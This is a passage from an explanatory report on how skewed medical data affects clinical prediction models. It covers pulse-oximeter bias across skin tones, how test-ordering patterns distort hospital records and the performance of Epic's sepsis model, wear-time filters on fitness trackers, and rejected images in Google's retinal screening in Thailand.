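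The difference is therefore only about 5% or 6%. Two older formulas did worse on patients with readings below 97%, with errors 18% larger for Black patients. The study can't show how much of any of these gaps comes from the oximeter. The researchers compared the size of the errors but not their direction, so it is unclear whether the network overestimated oxygen in Black patients, as would be expected from hidden hypoxaemia.

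The models did not include skin pigmentation because an earlier study had found that it barely improved such estimates. This suggests that including it would have little effect on average accuracy. But average accuracy across all patients can stay almost the same even if a few more of them fall on the wrong side of an alarm threshold.

### Testing oximeters across skin tones

The FDA judges an oximeter's accuracy mainly by a single number, which combines the average error with the scatter:

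Arms = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

The current guidance, from 2013, requires manufacturers to include only two people with dark skin, or 15% of the participants if that is more. With so few, a device can meet the overall accuracy limit despite a serious error in people with dark skin. Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 volunteers, three of them with dark skin. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups, but the readings average 3 points too high in those three. The root-mean-square error (Arms) is √(9 + 4) = 3.6 for the three and √(0.15 × 9 + 4) = 2.3 for all 20, which is below a limit of 3.

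In January 2025, the FDA published a draft replacement. It recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults while they breathe air with less and less oxygen, and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of measurements. Staff would grade each person's forehead on the ten-level Monk Skin Tone scale and use an instrument to measure skin colour on the forehead and where the sensor sits. At least a quarter of the participants would come from each of three bands of the scale (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10).

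The draft requires an overall Arms below 3% and limits how far the average error may differ between any two bands. The limit is 3.5 points when the true saturation is between 70% and 85%, and 1.5 points when it is higher. The 0.7-point gap in the pooled hospital data would fall within both limits. The draft doesn't set a separate limit on scatter for each band, so an oximeter could pass even if its readings were noticeably noisier on dark skin. The volunteers are also healthy, whereas many hospital patients have poor circulation.

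The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to meet the new criteria without major changes, and it plans to list online the models whose labelling says they perform comparably across skin tones. Healthcare Dive reports that the draft does not cover oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online. A developer who trains a model on home readings may well be using data from these devices.

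The guidance would not be legally binding even in its final form, and progress on it has been slow. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit.

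### Comparing the sensor with blood before training

Developers can check their own data for this problem before training a model. They match each arterial sample with the latest oximeter reading from the previous few minutes and subtract one from the other. They then calculate the average error, the scatter and the rate of hidden hypoxaemia for each patient group on each model of oximeter, grouping patients by measured skin tone, or by recorded race if skin tone wasn't measured. They should also compare how often each group had the blood test.

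If the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points and each patient contributes one pair of readings, 100 patients in each of two groups would be enough to estimate the difference in average error only to within about 1.1 points either way. To get within half a point, a developer would need about 500 patients in each group for every model of oximeter.

Many hospitals may be unable to make the comparison by device. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Valbuena and colleagues had a record of which brand of oximeter produced each reading, so they couldn't tell whether some oximeter models are much worse than others. To find out, hospitals would have to start storing the device model with each reading.

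## Hospital records: which tests are ordered, when, and how illness is defined

Most laboratory results in a hospital's electronic records, such as arterial oxygen measurements, exist only if a doctor ordered the test. The records therefore reflect what staff suspected and how they work, as well as the patient's condition.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the staff's decisions about when to test patients predict survival without the test results. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive about three years later. For each of 210 types of laboratory test, they compared the results of two consecutive tests with their timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap between them) as predictors. For 36 types, neither the results nor the timing improved on a prediction from age,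 sex and race. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the results did.

Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal when tested at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived if the count was abnormally low and 91.4% if it was abnormally high. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless the patient is already in hospital or seriously ill. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

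For 127 of the 210 test types, a model that used both the timing and the results of tests did better than a model that used either alone. The mere fact that a test was ordered was also linked to a higher or lower risk of death, depending on the test. Patients who had a blood gas test were more likely to die than similar patients who hadn't. Those who had a cholesterol test were less likely to die, because doctors often order cholesterol tests at routine check-ups.

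This is informative observation: the fact that a measurement was taken, or is missing, itself carries information about the patient. (The choice of scanner did the same in the hip X-rays, and gaps in the data from wearable devices can do so too.)

What the time of a test indicates about a patient depends on the hospital's routine. Many hospitals collect blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review. A 4 am test may mean only that the patient stayed overnight if the hospital starts this collection at 4 am, but it suggests that somebody was worried about the patient if collection starts at 6 am. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that was at least partly due to staff testing the sicker patients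 more often. Researchers had first attributed the rhythm to the body clock.

Developers who leave out patients with too few test results will end up with a sicker set of patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and found that a very ill group had five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest group.

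### When "lactate measured" changes its meaning

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors measure it when they suspect sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can be fatal. Suppose hospitals A and B admit identical groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 patients in each group develop sepsis. Doctors at A order a lactate test only if they suspect sepsis, while B tests everyone on admission.

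| Lactate | Patients at A | With sepsis at A | Patients at B | With sepsis at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 45 (75%) | 110 | 55 (50%) |
| Normal | 90 | 25 (28%) | 890 | 45 (5%) |
| Not measured | 850 | 30 (3.5%) | 0 | none |

At A, 47% of the tested patients develop sepsis. A model that used only whether lactate was measured would have an AUC of 0.81 there. At B, it would give every patient a 47% risk and have an AUC of 0.50.

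The same test result also indicates a different risk at A than at B, even though the two laboratories use the same method. A patient with normal lactate has a 28% risk at A, because something else had already worried the doctor, compared with 5% at B.

A developer at A can handle the missing results in two simple ways. One is to add a missingness indicator, an input that records whether the test was done. The model's AUC is then 0.82 at A and 0.74 at B, but at B it predicts 330 cases of sepsis instead of 100. The other is to fill in every missing result as normal. The AUC is then 0.72 at A and 0.74 at B, and the model predicts 135 cases at B. Here the indicator raises the AUC at A but makes the predicted risks at B much less accurate.

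### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals installed. The model did badly in several outside tests. In one, published in 2021, its AUC was 0.63. It flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its flags were correct, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

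One of the sepsis model's predictors was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so the model could flag sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat. When another team used only the predictions made before treatment, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

Version 2, released in 2022, replaced the original regression with a large set of small decision trees, and hospitals can now adjust it to their own past data. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

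Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Each system had adjusted the model to its own patients before switching it on. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before the patients met the sepsis criteria.

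| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits wrongly flagged, per 1,000 (approximate) | 160 | 110 | 60 | 40 |
| Alerts to check per correct one, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

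Version 2 beat the original at every site. Its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture (a laboratory check for bacteria).

Even at MetroHealth, which had the best AUC, staff would still have to check 21 alerts to find one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but most of the remaining alerts are still false. Despite the better AUC, a smaller share of flagged visits involved sepsis at MetroHealth than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

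The 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, which removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If these cases count as missed, the model detected about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. How quickly staff draw blood and the laboratory processes it thus affects how many patients the model can help.

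### How much is due to local practice

Wong and colleagues suggest that the sites differed partly because of delays in blood counts and two differences in their patients. The model seems to detect sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. Michigan and Oregon also contributed data only from specialist referral centres, which treat patients with more complex conditions.

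The mix of visits may explain much of the range in AUC. Half the visits to MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, so many were probably emergency visits by low-risk patients, who are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. This effect can be large. In Boston, Dutta and colleagues found that their version of the model had an AUC of 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

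The study can't separate these explanations because the four systems differed in all of them at once. The thresholds can't be used to infer local practice either, because each system had its own adjusted model, so a score of 14 at Michigan may not mean the same as a 14 at Emory.

Doctors also received the alerts while treating patients. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to count as a sepsis case, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which is somewhat reassuring. But the original model had already been sending alerts, so the earlier rate may have had the same bias.

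Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided both complications by running version 2 without local adjustment at three Boston-area hospitals, where doctors did not see the scores. The AUC was 0.86, within the range of the four adjusted models. At a threshold of 25, the model gave about six false alarms for every correct one.

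That result counts each visit once. Tuttle and colleagues used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole visit. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. When the researchers judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

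### One model, three definitions of sepsis

No single test can confirm sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to the records. Dutta and colleagues scored one model against three sets of rules, using the same 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in and around Boston:

- Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, looks for signs that doctors suspected an infection (cultures and antibiotics) together with organ damage.
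- SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, looks for signs of inflammation, such as fever, together with organ damage.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for tracking sepsis nationally, requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ damage.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
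| Share of visits | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Average precision | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |

Average precision is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all possible thresholds. The model's average precision was highest for Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on, and Dutta and colleagues conclude that it did best there. But random guessing would give an average precision equal to the share of visits with sepsis, which depends on the definition used. The model's average precision was about 8 times that level for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event. By this comparison, as by the AUC, it did best on SEP-1. A hospital would still get more correct flags under Sepsis-3, simply because more patients meet that definition.

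If changing only the definition can move the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same patients and scores, a similar gap between two hospitals may have nothing to do with the model. Studies that use the same named definition can also apply it differently. Wong and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both used Sepsis-3, but Wong and colleagues measured organ damage with the full SOFA score, which includes laboratory results, while Tuttle and colleagues used a short version based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness.

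Sepsis definitions that require cultures and antibiotics also depend on doctors' habits. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case, so a hospital that orders cultures more readily will record more sepsis among identical patients.

In the real data, when Dutta and colleagues used only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the model lost no significant accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis, although cutting off the scores at the first culture or antibiotic order made little difference. However, average precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate analysis, which suggests that it covered a sicker group of patients, and the drop in AUC may partly reflect this difference in patients.

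### Avoidable and unavoidable causes of failure

A model based on hospital records can fail at a new site because of how developers built or used it (an experimental cause) or because of how hospitals produce their data (an inherent cause). Careful work by developers can remove experimental causes but not inherent ones.

One experimental cause is overfitting, where the model learns chance patterns in its training data. Another is an information leak, where the training data contain something nobody would know when making the prediction. For example, if developers cut off the records of patients with sepsis when it begins but keep everyone else's until discharge, a model can learn that patients being prepared for discharge don't have sepsis.

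Developers can also apply a model to the wrong question. A model from the 1990s predicted which pneumonia patients would survive with normal hospital care, and its developers hoped to use it to decide who could go home. Patients with asthma had a low predicted risk of death, but only because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care.

Mismatched definitions, including mismatched codes and units, are also experimental causes. Many hospitals label laboratory tests with LOINC, an international system of codes, but two hospitals may choose different codes for equivalent tests. If a model isn't set up to read the new hospital's code for lactate, the test will seem to be missing. The model from hospital A with a missingness indicator would then give a patient with high lactate a risk of 3.5% instead of 75%. Mismatched units can cause the opposite error. A normal lactate of 1 mmol/L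 is about 9 mg/dL, and a model built for mmol/L would treat that 9 as dangerously high. Developers can find both errors by comparing each test's frequency and typical values at the two hospitals.

Inherent causes of variation between hospitals include differences in how common a disease and its causes are, and in which tests staff order, when and for whom. Nearly all inputs vary between hospitals, so deleting every one that does would leave developers little to predict with.

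### Whether a model should use missing tests

The argument for missingness indicators is that a doctor's suspicion is evidence. A radiologist, for example, wants to know why a colleague ordered an X-ray. The argument against them is that ordering habits can change without any change in the patients. The model can cause this change itself, for instance if its alerts prompt doctors to order more lactate tests and those orders then raise its scores.

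Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, trained sepsis models on intensive care data from one US hospital system and tested them on another. When the models used a patient's entire stay to decide whether sepsis had occurred, missingness indicators raised the AUC from 0.889 to 0.907 and improved calibration, so they remained useful in the second system. This task is much easier than predicting sepsis in advance, because an entire stay includes tests that doctors ordered after they recognised sepsis. When the models had to predict sepsis every hour from earlier data only, the AUC was 0.757 with indicators and 0.766 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The indicators led to earlier detection but also more false alarms.

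The same paper describes a 2019 competition in which teams built sepsis models and the organisers tested them at a hospital system whose data no team had seen. Scores dropped substantially there, and dropped more for models that used elaborate information about missing tests than for those that used simple indicators or none.

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, define a clinical presence shift as a change in when staff collect data and which data they collect, while the patients and their illnesses stay the same. They studied one by comparing weekday and weekend admissions in a Boston hospital's records of 31,692 intensive care patients. Among patients who went on to do well, those admitted at weekends had fewer tests.

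The researchers trained one version of each type of model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, then tested both on new weekend patients. A smaller difference in performance between the two versions means the model copes better with the change. The C-index (the AUC's equivalent for survival times) differed by 0.016 for a model that ignored the timing of tests and which ones were missing, and by 0.011 for a model that used both as inputs. The researchers' own model, which also learned to predict which tests would come next and when, had the same difference of 0.011.

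The researchers conclude that models transfer less well to new settings when they ignore the pattern of testing. The evidence is weak, because the gap of 0.005 is smaller than the uncertainty in each figure, about 0.01. The results do count against the common assumption that leaving out this information makes a model safer to use in a new setting. But weekdays and weekends at one hospital probably differ much less than two hospitals do, and the theoretical argument for the researchers' own model applies only to very small changes.

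What matters is whether staff in both places order tests for the same reasons, unlike those at hospitals A and B.

### Mortality models moved between hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used data from 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 US hospitals. Only the ten largest hospitals had enough data to train separate models, so the researchers trained a simple regression at each of these and tested it at the other nine. The median AUC was 0.80 (interquartile range 0.78 to 0.83). The median calibration slope was 0.85, so the predicted risks were usually too extreme.

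Moving the model accounted for only part of this difference. A model's AUC was typically only 0.018 lower at another hospital than at the one where it was trained, and some models did better elsewhere. But the AUC typically fell by 0.087 for models trained at the hospital with the most data, where unusually few patients died.

When the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions, the median slope rose to 0.97 and the typical loss in AUC almost disappeared. The greater variety of hospitals may not fully explain the improvement, because the regional models also trained on 5,000 stays instead of 1,631, and more data reduces overfitting. Pooling didn't remove the differences between racial groups in how often the models missed patients who died.

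These models had no missingness indicators, but how often staff took measurements could still affect them. The researchers used the worst value of each measurement from the first 24 hours, which tends to be more extreme when staff measure more often. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure varies around 120 with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of four independent readings averages about 110, and the lowest of 24 averages about 100. A patient checked every hour would therefore seem sicker than an identical patient checked every six hours.

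Singh and colleagues found that the distribution of every predictor varied between hospitals. Region, size and teaching status explained only part of this, and the database had no information on budgets or workload, so the study can't show how much of the variation came from the patients and how much from their care.

More flexible models may lose more performance when moved to a different hospital data set. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) reports that the AUC of mortality models fell by about 0.06 for logistic regression and 0.115 for a neural network after such a move.

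### A local model and a shared one

One proposal for dealing with inherent causes would split the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each hospital, would estimate the patient's actual condition from the local records. A disease model, shared by all hospitals, would predict the outcome from that condition. In the lactate example, the process models at A and B would each learn what a missing or normal result implies at that hospital and give the disease model an estimate of how ill the patient is.

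De Fauw and colleagues used two neural networks to analyze three-dimensional scans of the retina. The first mapped the layers of tissue, and the second used the map to recommend whether the patient should see a specialist. On scans from a new type of scanner, the share of wrong recommendations rose from 5.5% to 46%. The researchers retrained only the mapping network on images from the new scanner, and the error rate fell to about 3%.

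Hospital records are harder to handle than retinal scans. Experts can outline the layers of a retina to train the mapping network, but nobody can label a patient's true condition as directly. If the process model estimates that condition poorly, differences between hospitals will still affect the shared model. Retraining the whole model at each hospital, as Epic allows, is simpler, but it mixes what the model learns about sepsis with what it learns about that hospital's routines, so other hospitals can't easily reuse the retrained model.

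## Wrist trackers and retinal photographs: data discarded by quality rules

Researchers or software may discard wrist-tracker data and retinal photographs that fail a quality rule. For example, a study might keep only the days on which a person wore a tracker for at least ten hours, and screening software might grade only photographs that are sharp enough. These rules are the same for everyone, but illness, work and clinic conditions affect who can meet them, so they may remove much more data from some groups than from others.

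The rules exist because incomplete or unclear data can mislead. If someone takes 8,000 steps in a day but wears the tracker for only half of it, the tracker may record only 4,000. Software may miss a disease when it grades a dark, blurred photograph. Researchers use "compliance" to mean how closely patients or staff follow the measuring protocol, and a filter on wear time is meant to remove the days when compliance was poor.

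### Who wears a tracker, and for how long

Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Population differences in wearable device wear time*, studied Fitbit data from 11,901 participants in the US research programme All of Us. The programme did not supply these trackers. Instead, people who already owned a Fitbit chose to share its data, an arrangement known as "bring your own device". As a result, 81% of the group were White, 5% were Black and 6% were Hispanic. About 39% had an advanced degree, and only 148 people said they had no health insurance. (A newer release of the data, covering about 60,000 people, includes some from under-represented communities who received a Fitbit from the programme.)

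Even among these owners, people with higher incomes and more education wore the tracker more. People in their sixties wore it the most, about 40 minutes a day more than people in their twenties. Black and Hispanic participants wore it for almost half an hour less a day than White participants, and the share of days on which Hispanic participants wore it was also 6.2 percentage points lower.

A half-hour difference in average wear time can change how many days a cut-off discards. If daily wear follows a bell curve with a mean of 13 hours and a standard deviation of 3 hours, a rule requiring at least ten hours of wear discards 16% of days. If the mean is half an hour lower, the rule discards 20%.

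People who reported depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks also wore the tracker on 6.0 percentage points fewer days than people without them, and the gap grew with symptom severity. The gap was 3.7 points for anxiety and 7.5 points for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure in normal activities. The number of hours per day that people wore the tracker hardly differed.

The gap was much larger for people with a diagnosis of major depression in their medical records. The share of days on which they wore the tracker was 59.7 percentage points lower than for people without the diagnosis, and they wore it for 9.6 fewer hours a day. Hurwitz and colleagues suggest that people with a diagnosis were more severely ill. That probably explains some of the difference, but a tenfold jump is hard to reconcile with their other results. People with any mental disorder wore the tracker on more days than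 people with no recorded illness, and after a mental disorder was diagnosed, daily wear fell by only about 25 minutes more than in the healthy group. The days counted for people with depression may have included long periods when they had no tracker or had stopped using it.

### Most of the lost days had no data at all

Hurwitz and colleagues then applied a common quality rule, which keeps a day only if the person wore the tracker for at least ten hours and took between 100 and 45,000 steps. The rule removed 74.4% of days from people with major depression and 20.9% of days from everyone else. They present this as evidence that the ten-hour threshold is biased against people with depression, but their counts suggest a different explanation when days with no recorded wear are separated from days with too little.

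| | Major depression | No major depression |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 78,975 | 587,925 |
| No recorded wear | 57,042 (72.2%) | 84,646 (14.4%) |
| Some wear, but removed by the rule | 1,690 (2.1%) | 38,290 (6.5%) |
| Kept | 20,243 (25.6%) | 464,989 (79.1%) |

Among days with some wear, the rule removed 7.7% in the depression group and 7.6% in the other group. Nearly all of the imbalance between the groups came from days with no recorded wear, which a one-hour threshold would also have removed.

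The imbalance is still a serious problem, because an analysis of the remaining data covers only a quarter of the days from people with depression. But lowering the threshold would recover very few of the missing days. To get the rest, researchers would need to find out why the tracker recorded nothing, and perhaps help people keep wearing it.

### When resting counts as not wearing the tracker

The Fitbit data did not directly record whether someone was wearing the device, so Hurwitz and colleagues estimated wear time by counting the hours with at least one recorded step. An inactive person who wears the tracker all day can therefore appear to have taken it off.

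Suppose Anna and Ben each wear a tracker for 14 waking hours. Anna takes 500 steps an hour, or 7,000 in total. Ben, who is depressed, takes 500 steps an hour for nine hours and spends the other five in bed, for a total of 4,500. A step-based measure of wear time counts only nine hours for Ben, so a rule requiring at least ten hours excludes his day. If researchers keep the day but divide his steps by those nine hours, Ben and Anna both average 500 steps an hour, which hides the 2,500-step difference in their totals.

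Hurwitz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may underestimate wear, but argue that even sedentary people rarely record exactly zero steps in an hour. This may be true for someone working at a desk, but it seems less likely for someone who spends the afternoon in bed. The researchers suggest using heart rate instead, since a tracker can detect a pulse while its wearer is resting.

### Five ways to handle short days

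To see how much the choice of method matters, Hurwitz and colleagues used five methods to estimate how many fewer steps people with major depression take. All five allowed for age, sex, and race or ethnicity. (This comparison drew on up to 14,820 people, more than the main analysis.)

| Method | Depression days kept | Other days kept | Fewer steps with depression (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
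| Ten-hour filter | 25.6% | 79.1% | 999 a day (727 to 1,271) |
| Adjusting for hours worn | 100% | 100% | 796 a day (551 to 1,041) |
| Steps per hour worn | 27.8% | 85.6% | 55 an hour (34 to 76) |
| Matching days by hours worn | 30.1% | 4.0% | 402 a day (−25 to 828) |
| Varying the threshold from 1 to 10 hours | varies | varies | clear difference at every threshold |

Filtering assumes that the discarded days were similar to the remaining ones, which is doubtful if people take the tracker off when they feel worst.

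**Adjusting for hours worn** keeps every day and adds wear time to the statistical model. The simplest version assumes that each extra hour of wear adds the same number of steps. The method recovers 181,668 days that the filter removes, but 141,688 of them had no recorded wear. Under the step-based definition of wear, those days also have no recorded steps, so they contain no information about how active the person was.

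Using **steps per hour** means assuming that people are as active when the tracker is off as when it is on. A difference of 55 steps an hour comes to 770 steps over a 14-hour day, close to the result from adjustment. The rate can be very inaccurate for a day with only an hour or two of wear, so Hurwitz and colleagues recommend setting a minimum wear time.

**Matching** pairs each depression day with a day of equal wear from the other group. It relies on the matched days being representative of the rest, but here it discarded 93% of the data, and the days it selected from the comparison group had unusually little wear. The method kept 23,760 depression days, but only 21,933 depression days had any wear, so at least 1,800 of the matched ones had none. Pairing two days of zero steps pulls the estimated difference towards zero.

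Varying the threshold is meant to find a cut-off at which both groups have similar wear time on the remaining days. None of the ten thresholds, including the standard ten hours, achieved this.

Hurwitz and colleagues take the drop from 999 to 796 steps as a sign that part of the apparent difference in activity came from differences in wear. The drop could also be an overcorrection. If Ben's hours in bed count as hours without the tracker, adjusting for wear removes some of the inactivity that the researchers are trying to measure. They can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because they infer both wear and activity from the same steps. People with depression take fewer steps under all five methods, but a developer who needs the size of the difference would want a separate measure of wear.

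Hurwitz and colleagues suggest that wear time might also help a model predict depression. But like the missingness indicators in the sepsis example, it could mean something else at a new site. A clinic that hands out trackers and calls patients who stop wearing them would weaken the link between low wear and illness.

### When the definition of a valid day matters

In *Using Wear Time for the Analysis of Consumer-Grade Wearables' Data* (2025), Baroudi, Zernicke and colleagues measured wear time by heart rate, which a Fitbit records every minute while someone is wearing it. This method counts rest and sleep as wear, but it may overestimate wear somewhat. In six groups of people, they compared three definitions of a valid day: any day, a day with more than 1,000 steps, and a day with more than 19.2 hours of wear (80% of 24 hours).

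People caring for patients who had received stem cell transplants wore their trackers for an average of 20.8 hours a day. Applying the strictest quality rule instead of none changed their average daily count by fewer than 15 steps. Cancer patients aged 5 to 20 wore theirs for an average of 9.8 hours a day, and the same change of rule shifted their average by almost 2,000 steps. The choice of rule matters much more in groups that are too young or too ill to wear the tracker nearly all the time.

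Changing the quality rule had little effect on the average daily step count of 2,107 university students, but it shifted the personal averages of about a quarter of them by more than 1,000 steps, and one student's by almost 7,000. A common scale classes people as sedentary below 5,000 steps a day and highly active above 10,000, so a change of rule could move that student from one end of the scale to the other.

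The strictest rule also conflicted with what the students had agreed to do. The study that collected their data asked them to wear the tracker for 40 hours a week. A student who wore it for eight hours on each of five days would have followed the instructions exactly but had no valid days under this rule.

How much wear is enough also depends on what researchers want to measure. Average daily heart rate barely changed whichever definition was used. To estimate a person's heart rate while walking, Baroudi and colleagues needed about 304 minutes of walking on average, which could come from many short periods of wear. About one student in ten had enough walking data but no day that passed the strictest rule. Using these short periods assumes that people don't choose particular times to wear the tracker. If they wear it only for brisk exercise, their estimated walking heart rate will be too high.

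### Why nights of sleep go missing

*Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* (Mobley, Gittner and colleagues, 2026) examined why data from sleep trackers are missing. Researchers gave Garmin watches to 300 women aged 18 to 24 in three slum communities in Kampala, Uganda, and asked them to wear the watches for five days and nights. One watch was not returned. The other 299 should have recorded 1,495 nights, but 455 of these (30%) were missing.

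The share of missing nights rose from 22% on the first night to 47% on the fifth. The watches had a nominal battery life of five days, and field staff reported that some ran out early. A study that required all five nights would have excluded 58% of the women, many of them probably because of a flat battery.

Battery problems don't explain all of the missing sleep data. Thirty-seven watches recorded no sleep on any night, but 28 of them recorded both heart rate and physical activity, so they were working at least part of the time. The women may have taken them off at night or worn them too loosely. Some mentioned discomfort about a partner's or child's reaction. Only three women said they had removed the watch, but the study paid participants to wear it, which gave them a reason not to admit taking it off.

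Mobley and colleagues' regression model also linked missing nights to employment, with odds 1.95 times as high for women with jobs as for women without (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.89). With 30% of nights missing overall, this implies that about 40% were missing for women with jobs and 25% for the others. But the article also describes the two groups' rates as about equal, so the link needs checking. If the link is real and working women also sleep less, averaging only the recorded nights would overstate how much the whole group sleeps.

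Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the researchers have recorded, such as employment or the night of the study. In that case, they can estimate the missing values from the recorded ones without bias. Data are "missing not at random" if that chance depends on the missing value itself, for example if women take the watch off because they can't sleep.

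Mobley and colleagues conclude that their data are probably missing at random, because a model could predict the missing nights from recorded variables with an AUC of 0.70. This shows that the gaps aren't purely accidental, but sleep itself may still have played a part, since nobody knows how the women slept on the missing nights. The model also identified only 136 of the 455 missing nights, so unrecorded causes may explain many of the others. Asking the women each morning how they had slept would have provided some evidence of whether sleep played a part.

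### Photographs that the software would not grade

A quality rule can also directly affect patients' care, as it did when Google tested its screening software in Thailand. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. The results could take ten weeks, while the software could produce a result in less than ten minutes.

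Google's developers trained the software on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject any below a set standard. An earlier test on images from the Thai programme analysed only gradable ones, so its reported accuracy did not reflect the photographs that the software would reject.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that clinics with limited resources struggled to produce photographs that met the software's quality threshold. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

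Patients whose photographs the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and the extra visits were unnecessary. They spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the software ran on remote servers. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 am and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

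If Google had lowered the quality threshold, patients would have made fewer wasted journeys, but the software would have graded images on which it was less reliable. Better lighting could reduce rejections without making the grades less reliable. The Google team also considered letting nurses judge borderline cases and changing the model to cope with imperfect images.

### The larger trial and the programme since

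In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the software on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images. Its specificity was 95.4%, about the same as theirs.

In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred to a specialist, for reasons that included signs of disease, poor eyesight and photographs that the software couldn't grade. The referral rate therefore reflects the quality of the photographs as well as the patients' health. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images are rejected, a range that probably reflects differences between sites. The trial also left out patients if staff could not photograph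 their eyes.

*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a published comment on the trial, lists problems with cameras and their operators among the practical obstacles. It calls several of the expected benefits, including more patients following up on a referral, "implied but unproven", and notes that better screening won't help patients who can't get specialist care afterwards.

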